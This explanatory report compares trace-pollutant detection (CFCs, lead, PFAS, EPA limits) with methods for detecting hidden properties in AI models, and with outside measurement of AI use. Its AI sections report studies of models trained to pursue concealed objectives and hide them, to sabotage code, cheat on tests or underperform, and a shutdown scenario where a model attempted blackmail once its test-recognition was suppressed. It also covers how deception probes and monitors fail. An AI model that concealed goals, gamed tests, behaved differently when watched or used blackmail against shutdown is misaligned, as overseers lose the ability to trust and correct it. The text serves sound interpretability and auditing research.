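The balloon samples of 1975 showed that CFCs reached the stratosphere and broke down there, but they did not show whether another process was also removing them. If another process removed CFC-11 as fast as the stratosphere did, the gas's lifetime would be 25 years, and both its eventual amount and the chlorine it released in the stratosphere would be half as large. To rule that out, researchers had to track both emissions and concentrations for years. The lifetimes they had measured by 1995 were within the ranges calculated in the 1970s and left little room for another such process.

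Critics were right until the 1980s that nobody had observed a loss of ozone. The hole then found over Antarctica was far deeper than models had predicted. Molina and Rowland had considered only reactions between gases, and had acknowledged that almost nothing was known about reactions on particles. Reactions on the particles of polar clouds made the Antarctic loss so severe. The 1974 theory had identified the right cause but did not predict where the damage would be worst.

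### Evidence that lead and PFAS cause harm

Patterson's measurements of ice and seawater showed that people's exposure to lead had risen enormously, but not that ordinary exposure made anyone ill. In 1979 the American psychiatrist Herbert Needleman and his colleagues reported that children with more lead in their milk teeth did worse on intelligence tests, even though they had no symptoms of lead poisoning. Critics replied that poverty or other family differences might explain the lower scores, and the dispute lasted for years. A national survey also found that the average lead level in Americans' blood fell by more than a third between 1976 and 1980, as refiners put less lead in petrol. This was good evidence that restricting lead in petrol would reduce exposure.

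Toxicologists initially had almost no data on PFAS. In 1978, 3M tested PFOS on monkeys, and all those on the highest dose died. Evidence about people took much longer to gather. After a lawsuit over PFOA in drinking water near a Du Pont factory in West Virginia, researchers collected blood samples and medical histories from about 69,000 people. By 2012 a panel of epidemiologists had found a "probable link" between PFOA and six diseases, including kidney and testicular cancer. Many of these people had drunk heavily contaminated water, so the results were less conclusive about the effects of the lower levels found in most people's blood.

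The EPA now links PFAS to thyroid disease, liver damage and immune system damage, according to the CNN report *Key landmark regulations against ‘forever’ toxins removed by Trump administration* (LaMotte, 2026).

### From detection to restriction

| | CFCs | Lead | PFAS in blood |
|---|---|---|---|
| First signs of wide spread | About 1970 in Ireland; 1971–72 in both hemispheres | 1963, in surface seawater | 1968, as organic fluorine; 1975, 3M matches it to PFOS |
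| Evidence of harm | 1974, theory; 1985, ozone hole | A known poison for centuries; 1979, effects in children without symptoms | 1978, monkeys; 2012, people near a factory |
| Early major restrictions | 1978, US ban on most CFC spray cans; 1987, Montreal Protocol | 1973, US rules to reduce lead in petrol | 2006, EU restrictions on PFOS; 2024, US drinking-water limits |
| Years from first sign to first restriction listed | About 8 | 10 | 38 |

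The length of these delays depends on which events mark the start and end. For PFAS, the delay is 31 years if it starts with 3M's match in 1975, and 56 years if it runs from 1968 to the American drinking-water limits.

The ten years for lead are a poor guide to how quickly clean analysis persuaded regulators. American car makers were about to fit catalytic converters, which lead ruins, so they needed unleaded petrol anyway. Lead was also already known to be a poison.

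CFCs were a new kind of hazard, but other scientists could quickly work out what Lovelock's measurements implied because he had published them. Spray cans were also easy to restrict because manufacturers could switch to pumps or other propellants. Refrigerators were harder to change, and the main international limits came only in 1987.

The delay for PFAS was partly technical, because outsiders could not tell which compound they had found. But 3M had known since 1975 that the compound's spectrum matched that of PFOS, and it had the monkey results three years later. Hansen's measurements helped bring about 3M's withdrawal from the market, but the earlier lack of an instrument like hers doesn't explain why the company did not disclose the match. If 3M had told Guy and Taves, university toxicologists could have started studying the right compound in the 1970s.

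### Do better instruments turn harmless traces into alarms?

Felsot argues that regulators increasingly regulate whatever chemists can detect. Better instruments detect pesticides in more places, people conclude that contamination is growing, and governments set lower limits, even though the hazard hasn't changed. Part of this problem has an older name, the "vanishing zero". If a law allows none of a substance, every improvement in the detection limit makes the law stricter without any new evidence of harm.

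The Delaney Clause, part of a 1958 American law, banned any cancer-causing additive from processed food and came to cover pesticide residues too. When it passed, chemists could detect residues at parts per million, according to Food Safety Magazine. Once they could detect parts per trillion, the same clause could apply to residues a million times smaller. Congress exempted pesticide residues from the clause in 1996.

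Canadian law also sets a target that moves as measurement improves. It defines the "virtual elimination" of a toxic substance as reducing releases until the concentration is too low to measure accurately with routine methods. *Lake Superior Has Lost over 90% of Its Pesticide HCH Load* predicts that three forms of an old pesticide in the lake will meet this definition between 2040 and 2043. The estimate assumes that chemists can measure down to 0.01 nanograms per litre. A method ten times more sensitive could postpone "elimination" by decades, even though the lake would be no dirtier.

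Felsot also points out how unreliable measurements can be near a legal limit. The US guideline for protecting aquatic life from DDT was one part per trillion, but three government laboratories had reporting limits of 1, 35 and 50. A river with 20 parts per trillion would have had twenty times the guideline amount, but two of the laboratories would not have reported it. In an earlier test, ten contract laboratories that were all supposed to be able to detect one part per billion measured known amounts of two weedkillers in stream water. For samples containing 50 parts per billion, one laboratory reported values from 13 to 44, and another from 85 to 170. Felsot cites a proposal to investigate readings above the lowest level chemists can measure reliably, but to punish polluters only above five times that level.

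Felsot is right that detecting more of a chemical doesn't make it more dangerous, and that regulators shouldn't penalise anyone because of a doubtful reading. But his argument works less well for substances that persist. If a person takes in the same small amount every day, and each molecule stays in the body for four years on average, the body will eventually hold about 1,460 days' worth. A tolerable daily dose can allow for this buildup, but only after somebody has studied the chemical's toxicity. The DDT figure Felsot uses allows for it by assuming 70 years of daily intake.

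The spread of a persistent substance is also hard to reverse. A factory can stop making CFC-11 within months, but if the average lifetime is 50 years, half of what is already in the air will still be there about 35 years later. Persistence is a good reason to limit production while the evidence is incomplete, though it doesn't show that drinking water with a detectable trace of a substance is always harmful.

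Toxicologists also disagree about how safe low doses are. In *The challenge of determining the health risks of low dose chemical exposures*, Wilson and Lein (2025) point to growing experimental evidence that extremely low exposures can affect health, which challenges the old rule that the dose makes the poison.

In August 2026 a US appeals court decided how much evidence of harm EPA needed to designate PFOA and PFOS as hazardous substances under the Superfund law, which covers the clean-up of contaminated sites. Industry groups had challenged the designation. The law applies to substances that "may present substantial danger". Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Rebuffs Challenge To EPA’s PFOA And PFOS Hazardous Substance Rule* reports that the court did not require EPA to prove that harm will occur, but held that the risk must be serious and real. National Law Review's *EPA’s PFAS Superfund Rule Is Here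 to Stay* reports that the groups did not ask the Supreme Court to review the decision, so it stands.

### A limit of 4 parts per trillion

In April 2024 EPA set the first national limits on PFAS in American drinking water. For each contaminant, the agency sets a health goal, which is not enforceable, and a legal limit, which must be as close to the goal as is feasible. Mondaq's *EPA Finalizes PFAS Drinking Water Regulation* gives these figures for PFOA and PFOS, to which the table adds GenX for comparison:

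| Compound | Health goal (parts per trillion) | Legal limit (parts per trillion) |
|---|---|---|
| PFOA | 0 | 4 |
| PFOS | 0 | 4 |
| GenX | 10 | 10 |

EPA set the limit for PFOA and PFOS at 4 parts per trillion because it judged that laboratories across the country could reliably measure down to that level, not because it had found that danger begins just above it. For GenX, the health goal was high enough to measure, so EPA could set the limit at the goal.

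Felsot's criticism applies only partly here. Toxicology and population studies led EPA to set a goal of zero, and the available instruments determined how close the legal limit could come to it. EPA also chose a level that laboratories could measure, not merely detect. Even so, by Felsot's rule of thumb, a result at the lowest measurable level is uncertain by about 30%, so water containing 4 parts per trillion could give a reading from 2.8 to 5.2. Better methods could justify a lower limit if water systems could also afford to remove the extra PFAS.

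Water systems must meet the limits by April 2029. On 18 May 2026, EPA proposed letting them apply for two more years, while keeping the limit of 4 parts per trillion. During an extension, a system with 12 parts per trillion or more of either compound would have to take temporary steps to reduce people's exposure, according to National Law Review's *EPA Proposes Changes to PFAS Drinking Water Rules* (2026). A second proposal would withdraw the limits on GenX, two other PFAS and certain mixtures. EPA says its only reason is that the previous administration did not follow the legally required steps. Neither proposal was final by 21 November, according to Jones's *EPA Rollback Plan for PFAS Drinking Water Standards* (2026), although LaMotte had reported on 18 May that the government had removed the limits covered by the second proposal.

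The limits also face a lawsuit. Chemical manufacturers call them arbitrary, and water utilities say polluters should pay for the treatment. In January 2026 the appeals court refused EPA's request to strike down the disputed parts without a full hearing, and it heard the case on 18 September, according to Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *PFAS in Drinking Water*. If EPA completes its second proposal, GenX will have no federal limit in drinking water, even in places like the Cape Fear basin.

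## Can present instruments find hidden properties inside an AI system?

Researchers can find some hidden properties by examining the numbers inside an AI model. Most of the evidence comes from models in which someone had planted the property. No current method can show that a model has no hidden properties.

Training sets a language model's weights, which are numbers, often billions of them, that determine what the model does. To run the model, a computer splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and processes them through a series of layers. The numbers it computes along the way, called activations, change with every token, while the weights stay the same until the model is retrained. In *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, compares activations to activity in the human brain because both carry information that is hard to decode.

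A hidden property is a tendency that ordinary use of the model doesn't reveal. It could be an objective that shapes the model's answers but is never stated in them, or a behaviour that appears only in response to a planted trigger, such as a particular phrase. It could also be an unintended trait that the model acquired from its training data, for example from text that another model wrote. Nobody can recognise such properties by looking through the model's weights.

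### Where the comparison with a pollutant breaks down

Much of the logic of trace analysis also applies to inspecting AI systems. An inspection method has signal and noise, can respond to something other than the property it is meant to detect, and needs a blank, meaning a model without that property. Researchers can also train a known property into a model and check whether the method finds it, much as chemists test a method by adding a known amount of lead to seawater.

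But researchers have no agreed unit for properties such as deception. Chemists can count CFC molecules, while a deception score of 2 in one model may mean something quite different in another. Lovelock could use one calibration in Ireland and Antarctica because CFC-11 is the same in both places, but retraining changes a model's weights, so researchers have to check their method again for each new version. A model may also behave differently when the text it receives looks like a test, whereas measuring the lead in snow doesn't change how much is there.

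### Linear probes

A linear probe turns the activations at one layer into a single score:

**score = w·a + b**

Here a is the list of activations, w is a list of the same length that researchers fit to examples, and b is a constant. (The numbers in w belong to the probe and are separate from the model's own weights.) The dot means multiplying each number in a by the matching number in w and adding up the results. To build a probe for deception, researchers:

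1. collect texts that people or other models have labelled honest or deceptive;
2. run the model on each text and record the activations at a chosen layer;
3. adjust w and b until deceptive texts score high and honest ones low;
4. choose a threshold and flag any new text that scores above it.

Real lists contain thousands of numbers, but suppose a is (2, −1, 0.5), w is (0.8, −0.4, 1.2) and b is −1.5. The score is 1.6 + 0.4 + 0.6 − 1.5 = 1.1, so a threshold of 1 would flag this text.

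Researchers usually summarise a probe's accuracy as its AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen deceptive example scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

A probe with a high AUROC can still perform poorly at the thresholds that matter. *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deception by AI agents that use software tools, reports an AUROC of 0.979 for its falsification probe on transcripts from a Gemini model. With the threshold set to wrongly flag 2% of neutral turns, the probe detected 56.8% of the transcripts containing falsification. At 1%, it detected only 18.9%. AUROC averages over all possible thresholds, including those too lax for monitoring, where almost any probe catches most of the deception.

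Even a 2% false-alarm rate is high when it applies to each turn. If errors were independent, a 20-turn task in which the system was honest throughout would have about a one-in-three chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.33).

The researchers replayed Gemini's transcripts through another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and recorded that model's activations, so the probe did not measure anything inside Gemini. This method can be used without the developer's help, but it can detect only what the transcript reveals to another model.

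Probes also have problems with selectivity. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) reports false positives on honest responses even in simple situations. Using a single probe for every kind of deception improved results by only 0.032 on the same scale as AUROC, while choosing the best probe for each kind after seeing the results improved them by 0.108. The paper recommends deciding which kind of deception to look for and matching the probe to it. That is sensible for monitoring a known risk, but somebody looking for a hidden property often doesn't know what kind it is.

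The training examples matter as much as the formula. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, found that probes scoring above 0.96 on clean test data became unreliable when the style of the text changed. Probes trained on more varied styles averaged 0.979 to 0.983 on styles absent from their training data. This is good evidence that the weakness came from narrow training data, but it doesn't show how well the improved probes would detect a new kind of deception.

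A probe can also fail in a way that makes information seem to be missing. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers fitted probes for truth using only cases where the model complied and answered truthfully. When the model answered falsely, these probes had an AUROC near zero at the final layer, which is far worse than guessing. They ranked nearly every true–false pair the wrong way round, so the activations must still have distinguished true from false. The probes probably failed because the truth and the model's answer always agreed in the training cases, which gave them no way to learn the difference between the two. Probes fitted to a mixture of truthful and deceptive cases reached an AUROC of 1.000.

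### Sparse autoencoders

A probe, like a targeted test for PFOS, finds only what researchers set it up to find. A sparse autoencoder is closer to non-target analysis. It is a separate small network that splits activations into many "features" without needing labelled examples. One part of the network converts a list of activations into a much longer list of feature strengths, and another part rebuilds the original activations from them. Training adjusts both parts to make this total as small as possible:

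**total = rebuilding error + λ × sum of the feature strengths**

The second term penalises using many features at once, and λ sets the size of the penalty, so most features are zero for any given token. Researchers then read the texts in which a feature is strongest, or ask another language model to describe those texts, and give the feature a label such as "criticism of government". The label is an interpretation and can be wrong.

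Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested whether probes work better on sparse autoencoder features than on raw activations. They tried conditions where the features might be expected to help: little training data, very unequal numbers of positive and negative examples, wrong labels, and test data unlike the training data. They also used the features to look for misleading correlations and poor-quality datasets. This seemed promising at first, but simpler methods gave similar results. They concluded that current sparse autoencoders have shortcomings, though the method could still be useful for other tasks.

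### Turning activations into words

In July 2026 Anthropic researchers published a method called the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which produces a list of words. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, build and use it as follows:

1. They choose a layer and run the model on 1,000 texts. For each text, they calculate how a tiny change in the activations at that layer would change the final layer's activations, at the same token and at later ones.
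2. They average these effects into a single table of numbers, J. (A table of such rates of change is called a Jacobian.)
3. They multiply new activations by J, then apply the model's own last step, which gives every token in its vocabulary a score.
4. They read the tokens with the highest scores.

In symbols, with U for the table the model uses to score tokens:

**readout = softmax(U × norm(J × a))**

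The norm step rescales the numbers, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. J is an average over many texts, so the readout shows which words the activations generally make more likely, now or later, and not only the next word in one particular text.

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a shorter account for general readers, describes a prompt that asks for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The model answers 8. The readout includes the word "spider", which is in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the activation pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed to 6. This change is stronger evidence than a probe provides, because a probe can detect information that the model doesn't use.

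Gurnee and colleagues call the set of patterns the lens picks out a "workspace", after a theory of consciousness, but the method's value for inspection doesn't depend on that comparison. They list several limits. The lens can identify only concepts that have a single token, and it lists them without showing how they are related. Readouts from roughly the first third of the layers are mostly unreadable, and some later ones make no sense. The model can also perform well-practised tasks without these patterns, so a thoroughly trained bad habit might not appear in the readout. Gurnee and colleagues do not claim that the lens is enough for monitoring.

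Neel Nanda, who leads a language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, reviewed the work in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), a collection Anthropic invited. He and two junior researchers repeated some of the experiments on an open-weight model, Qwen 3.6 27B. They reproduced the core findings, but tests on poetry and arithmetic failed, perhaps because Qwen is weaker or because the three made mistakes. Nanda considers the lens more useful for suggesting explanations of odd behaviour than for confirming them, and he expects many false positives.

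Other methods produce whole sentences. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two language models together. One writes a description of some activations, and the other tries to reconstruct the activations from the description alone. The training rewards accurate reconstruction. A good reconstruction shows that the text carries information about the activations, but doesn't prove that every statement in it is true. Gurnee's group warns that such methods can produce details with no basis in the activations.

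### Tests with known answers

In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model with a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. Developers often train language models using a second model, called a reward model, that scores their answers. Marks's group trained its model to exploit supposed biases in reward models, such as a preference for recipes containing chocolate, and to conceal this from users. Some teams could only send the model messages, while others could also examine its internals. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three teams found the objective.

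Gurnee's group later tried the J-lens on the same model. The words "reward" and "bias" appeared among the top 25 tokens on all three kinds of prompt tested, including ordinary ones such as "What is 17 times 23?". Neither word ever appeared for a comparison model without the objective, so this test had a proper blank. But the researchers already knew the objective. An investigator who didn't would have seen the two words among others such as "chat" and "assistant", and would have had to realise that they mattered. Nanda was impressed but suspects that planting a property can make a model's activations reflect it constantly, which might not happen with a property that arose by accident.

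The choice of prompts also matters. Other researchers had trained a different model in a way that led it to sabotage code. Words such as "fake" and "secretly" appeared in that model's readout on ordinary coding requests, but did not appear on prompts unrelated to coding.

AuditBench is a larger test, which planted 14 behaviours in versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta. One behaviour was a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another was giving only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic. Each model learned its behaviour from either documents describing it or conversations demonstrating it, and was then trained by one of two methods not to admit to it. This produced 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

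A Claude model acted as the investigator. It questioned each of the 56 models, usually with one additional tool, and then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. A run succeeded if any guess was right. The researchers repeated this 16 times for every combination of model and tool. These are some of the average success rates:

| What the investigator could use in addition to chat | Success rate |
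|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Many raw texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Many samples in which the model writes the user's side of the conversation | 53.2% |
| Many answers whose opening words the investigator's side supplies | 51.6% |
| Summaries of conversations from another automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Activations shifted towards a pattern found in honest answers | 22.3% |

The three most successful tools used a helper model to write many prompts, and none of them examines activations. When the investigator used the same techniques without a helper, it did no better than with chat alone, mainly because it used them too rarely or badly.

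Tools that read or change activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit. On models trained not to admit the behaviour, using the more effective training method, these tools lowered the rate by three or four percentage points. In the hardest group, no tool of any kind improved on chat by more than 2.1 points.

Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit overall, though they helped in one case. A model had learned to criticise proposed AI regulations, and the investigator noticed this in only 1 of 16 runs with chat alone. It noticed the behaviour in 8 runs with a sparse autoencoder that showed features related to regulation, and in 14 or 15 with several other tools. In another case, a model cheated on programming problems by writing the expected test results into its code. The autoencoder showed a relevant feature about the format of programming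 problems, but the investigator asked general questions about coding and missed the cheating.

These percentages are like the results of a chemist's recovery test, because all 56 models had a planted behaviour. They don't measure how often the investigator would report a hidden behaviour in a model without one, and an investigator told to make ten guesses will always name something. Sheshadri and colleagues also caution that their planted behaviours may be easier to find than ones that develop gradually during ordinary training. But a better investigator might find more with the same tools.

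Black-box methods, which use only a model's inputs and outputs, can also fail. In another 2025 test that Sheshadri's group cites, they weren't enough to identify models that deliberately performed below their ability.

A comparison of two instruments can mislead if the answer key comes from one of them. Gurnee's group gave an automated investigator readouts from the J-lens, sparse autoencoders or natural language autoencoders, and scored it on 18 claims about what had happened inside a Claude model. The J-lens did about as well as natural language autoencoders on four of the six transcripts. But the accepted answers came from the earlier study of natural language autoencoders, so any errors in that study would count as correct. This comparison is weaker than a test on a planted property, where researchers know at least part of the answer because they put it there.

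### Rare cases and false alarms

Even a very accurate detector produces mostly false alarms if what it looks for is rare. Suppose 1 conversation in 10,000 involves harmful deception, and a detector catches 99% of those conversations but also wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. In a million conversations:

| | Number | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive | 100 | 99 |
| Harmless | 999,900 | 9,999 |
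| Total | 1,000,000 | 10,098 |

**share of alarms that are right = 99 ÷ 10,098 ≈ 1%**

Catching every deceptive conversation would hardly change this, and only reducing false alarms would help much. For half its alarms to be correct, the detector could wrongly flag only about 1 in 10,000 harmless conversations. The chemists' three-standard-deviation rule has a false-alarm rate of 0.135%, which would still produce about 14 false alarms for every correct one.

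The falsification probe from *AgentDecept* would do much worse than the detector in the table. If its 1% false-alarm rate applied to whole conversations, it would catch about 19 of the 100 deceptive ones, and roughly 1 in 530 of its alarms would be correct. The rate applies to single turns, so the share of correct alarms would probably be even lower.

Such a detector is still useful, because people could check 10,098 conversations instead of a million and find 99 of the 100 bad ones. A second test with the same accuracy would reduce the false alarms to about 100 and keep 98 of the correct ones, so about half the remaining alarms would be right. This works only if the two tests make different mistakes, and two probes trained on the same examples may both flag the same harmless joke.

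The calculation also depends on what the investigator is looking for. An auditor examining one model for a concealed objective has one case rather than a million, and may have other reasons to suspect that the objective exists. But if developers screened thousands of model versions and very few had such an objective, the same problem would return.

Very low false-alarm rates are hard to verify. A detector would have to process about 30,000 harmless cases without a false alarm before researchers could be 95% confident that its rate was below 1 in 10,000. Those cases would also have to resemble the ones the detector will be used on.

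### When a model recognises a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) prompted 12 models to tell evaluations from real use, using 13 benchmarks, and reported AUROCs above 0.75. An earlier benchmark of 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources found AUROCs of up to 0.83 overall, and up to 0.95 for transcripts of agents carrying out tasks.

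These figures show that models can often recognise a test when asked, but not how often they do so unprompted. Counting how often a model writes "this is a test" gives only a minimum, because the model may recognise a test without mentioning it. Models that don't write out their reasoning mention being tested less than 1% of the time.

A model's activations provide some evidence that it can recognise a test without saying so. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that linear probes separated evaluation prompts from ordinary ones in all six open-weight models tested, with AUROCs above 0.7 at the best layer. But test prompts often differ from ordinary ones in style, so a probe might detect the style even if the model doesn't treat the prompt as a test. To find out whether recognition affects behaviour, researchers have to alter the recognition and see whether the behaviour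 changes.

Gurnee's group tried this with Claude Sonnet 4.5. In a fictional scenario, the model works as an email assistant and reads that an executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. Words such as "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the J-lens readout early in the prompt. The researchers then removed the activation patterns for these and similar words and ran the scenario 180 times with the patterns and 180 times without:

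| | Normal | Patterns removed |
|---|---|---|
| Model writes that the scenario is a test | 71% | 3% |
| Model attempts blackmail | 0 of 180 | 13 of 180 (7%) |

More repetitions of the normal test would probably not have revealed the problem. Finding no blackmail in 180 runs suggests a true rate below about 1.7%, but only for a model that can recognise the scenario as a test. The model still refused in 93% of the altered runs, often on the grounds that blackmail is wrong, so its good behaviour didn't depend entirely on recognising the test.

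Nanda doubts that the experiment isolates recognition. Removing the patterns may only have stopped the model from writing words like "test", and what it writes affects what it does next. He still expects some real effect, because the model never attempted blackmail in the normal runs, including about 52 in which it didn't mention a test. At a rate of 7%, three or four of those 52 should have involved blackmail.

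Testers can try to make evaluations look more like real use. Gurnee and colleagues used the J-lens readout to compute a rough score for evaluation awareness, then compared original prompts with versions rewritten to sound more realistic. The rewritten prompts had a lower average score in all 11 sets of tests, and the difference was statistically significant in eight. An earlier study with natural language autoencoders also found that realistic rewriting reduced the model's recognition of tests without eliminating it.

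## What can outsiders measure without the developer's permission?

Lovelock could sample CFC-11 because the wind carried it to him. A closed AI model stays on its developer's computers, and an outsider needs the developer's permission to read its weights or activations. But some evidence of AI leaves the developer's control. People publish text that models helped to write, satellites photograph data centres, companies sell access to models, and autonomous agents sometimes turn up on other people's servers. Outsiders can use this evidence to estimate how widely people use AI and how much computing power companies have, and to check whether a seller has swapped one model for another. They can learn much less about what a particular model is inclined to do.

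### Excess words in medical papers

Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, studied 15.1 million abstracts, the short summaries at the head of biomedical papers, from 2010 to 2024. They borrowed their method from studies of excess deaths during the COVID pandemic. For each word, they counted the share of abstracts that contained it in 2021 and 2022, before chatbots could have had much effect, and extended the trend in a straight line to 2024. Then they subtracted:

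**excess = actual share of abstracts − expected share**

The share of abstracts containing the word "potential" was 5.2 percentage points higher than expected, which suggests that language models had processed at least 5.2% of them. "Delves" was 28 times as common as expected but too rare to add much by itself, so the researchers counted abstracts that contained at least one word from a group. A group of 291 rarer words gave an excess of 13.6 percentage points, and a separate group of ten common words, including "crucial" and "notably", gave 13.4. They averaged the two and concluded that models had processed at least 13.5% of the 2024 abstracts.

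Earlier years serve as a control. Between 2013 and 2019, no word exceeded its expected share by more than one percentage point. Some words greatly exceeded theirs during the pandemic, but almost all of them described the subject itself, such as "coronavirus". The excess words of 2024 were nearly all stylistic, which a new research topic can't easily explain.

The subtraction gives a figure that is too low, because many authors would have used a word like "potential" anyway. If a chatbot edits such an abstract, the excess doesn't change. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, correct for this. Let β be the share of papers that a model helped to write:

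**actual share = (1 − β) × share in human text + β × share in model-assisted text**

Nobody knows the last share, but it can't exceed 1. Putting 1 in its place gives the smallest possible β:

**β ≥ (actual share − share in human text) ÷ (1 − share in human text)**

In December 2025 the word "these" appeared in 50% of abstracts, against an expected 33%. The simple excess is 17 points, but the new formula gives 0.17 ÷ 0.67, or at least 25%. The team repeated this with many groups of words and took the highest reliable result as its estimate. It used a different collection from the earlier study, about 1.2 million open-access papers with their full text:

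| | 2024 | 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstracts | 31% | 53% | 68% |
| Full papers | 52% | 77% | 89% |

The figure for full papers is higher partly because a model's help with a single passage can be enough to count.

The new formula magnifies any error in the expected share. For their breakdown by country, Holzwarth and colleagues used a fixed group of words, and 95% of all full papers in 2025 contained at least one of them. Their estimate for that group was 68%, which implies an expected share of about 84%. If people had picked up these words from chatbots, and 90% of unassisted papers would now contain one, the estimate would fall to 50% (0.05 ÷ 0.10). If people deliberately avoided the words, the estimate would be too low. The team tested its method on simulated papers and recovered the true share to within two percentage points. But it gave the simulation the correct human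 frequencies, so this didn't test the straight-line extrapolation from 2018–2022, which will become less reliable every year.

As a separate check, over 70% of respondents in a mid-2025 survey said they used language models for help with writing, which is close to the 2025 estimates. Estimates that rely on samples of model-written text agree less closely. Two earlier studies of the same computer-science abstracts got 35% and 18%, and Holzwarth and colleagues attribute the difference to the models and prompts each study used to produce its samples. Measuring excess vocabulary avoids this problem because it needs no sample from the developer.

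The method can't identify which abstracts had help or which model was used. It also can't easily compare groups of authors. The estimate for 2025 was 85% for papers from South Korea and 28% for papers from the United Kingdom, but Kobak and colleagues point out that native English speakers may be better at noticing and deleting the words that chatbots overuse.

### From a satellite image to megawatts

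Large AI data centres give off so much heat that much of their cooling equipment has to stand outdoors. This makes them hard to hide, as the research group Epoch AI notes in *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. The group estimates a site's power in several steps, which Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes:

1. Researchers find the site through news reports, permits or the images themselves. They look for cooling units, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation, because a warehouse or factory rarely has all three.
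2. They buy high-resolution images, identify the type of cooling, and count the units and their fans.
3. They estimate how much heat each unit can remove from the number and size of its fans and the floor space it takes up. For this they use a relationship fitted to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products.
4. They convert the heat into the power that the computers can draw:

**computer power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead**

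5. They compare the result with permits, company statements and any known number of chips.

The overhead in step 4 allows for heat from lighting and power supplies. At one building on Google's Omaha, Nebraska campus, the researchers counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit lists the towers' capacity as 144,480 gallons of water a minute, or about 212 megawatts. This is within 1% of the calculated figure, but it confirms only the cooling capacity. For a company like Google, Epoch AI assumes that the whole building draws at most 1.2 times the power its computers draw. The cooling capacity should lie between the computers' power draw and the building's, so the computers could draw from about 175 to 210 megawatts.

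Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates the whole campus's computer power at 237 megawatts in September 2026, and its chips as equivalent to 199,000 Nvidia H100s. The chip figure is less certain because it also depends on a guess about which chips Google installed.

Epoch AI expects 80% of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For Omaha, that range would be about 170 to 330 megawatts. Where the researchers had another figure for comparison, the cooling model's estimate was 77% to 118% of it. This is encouraging but not an independent test, because they had adjusted the model partly to fit those same figures. Combining several sources gives a better estimate. Six sources gave a total power between 139 and 190 megawatts for each building at OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, and the researchers settled on 147.

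Misidentifying equipment can cause much larger errors. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, the researchers mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which was implausible for a building of that size. As with the Michigan chemists' gloves, a smaller error might have gone unnoticed.

Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious external fans, so the cooling model doesn't cover them. Small sites are also easy to miss. As of 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence range of 30% to 79%. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* adds that the published method doesn't explain in detail how to analyse the images, which makes the work harder for others to repeat. A rival model from the research firm SemiAnalysis is available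 only to paying customers.

Even a perfect estimate of a site's capacity would not show who uses it or for what. Companies rent computing power from one another under contracts that are often secret, and Epoch AI marks Google DeepMind's use of the Omaha campus as speculative. Observers also cannot tell from the cooling fans whether the chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions.

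### Testing what a provider sells

Many companies sell access to language models through an API, which lets a customer's software send prompts and receive replies. The customer can't see which model produces the replies. To save money, a provider might substitute another model or store the weights less precisely, which may make the model worse.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treat this as a statistical question. The tester collects replies to the same prompts from the provider and from a copy of the model known to be genuine. A single pair of replies proves nothing, because a language model normally chooses its words partly at random and can answer the same prompt in many ways. The test therefore compares whole collections. It counts the positions at which two replies to a prompt have the same token, and averages over many pairs:

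**distance = average matches within the genuine replies + average matches within the provider's replies − 2 × average matches between the two**

Suppose two genuine replies match in 12 of 50 positions on average, and two replies from the provider also match in 12. If a genuine reply and a provider's reply match in 12 as well, the distance is 12 + 12 − (2 × 12) = 0. If they match in only 9, it is 12 + 12 − (2 × 9) = 6. The tester can check whether chance could produce a distance that large by mixing the two collections, splitting them at random and recalculating the distance many times.

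In simulations with 25 prompts and an average of ten replies to each, the test typically caught about 77% of the changes the researchers made, with a false-alarm rate of 5%. The researchers then tried it on commercial providers of four Llama models in the summer of 2024, at a cost of less than a dollar per audit. Of 31 services, 11 gave replies that differed detectably from those of the weights Meta had released, whereas false alarms would account for only one or two.

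The test was much weaker at detecting the smallest loss of precision, but surprisingly good at detecting retraining. When Gao and colleagues lightly retrained a Llama model on computer code, its continuations of Wikipedia articles changed enough for the test to detect. But a detected difference doesn't show what the provider changed or whether the replies got worse, and it could come from an accidental software error. A model that misbehaves only after a rare trigger would also pass if none of the prompts contained the trigger.

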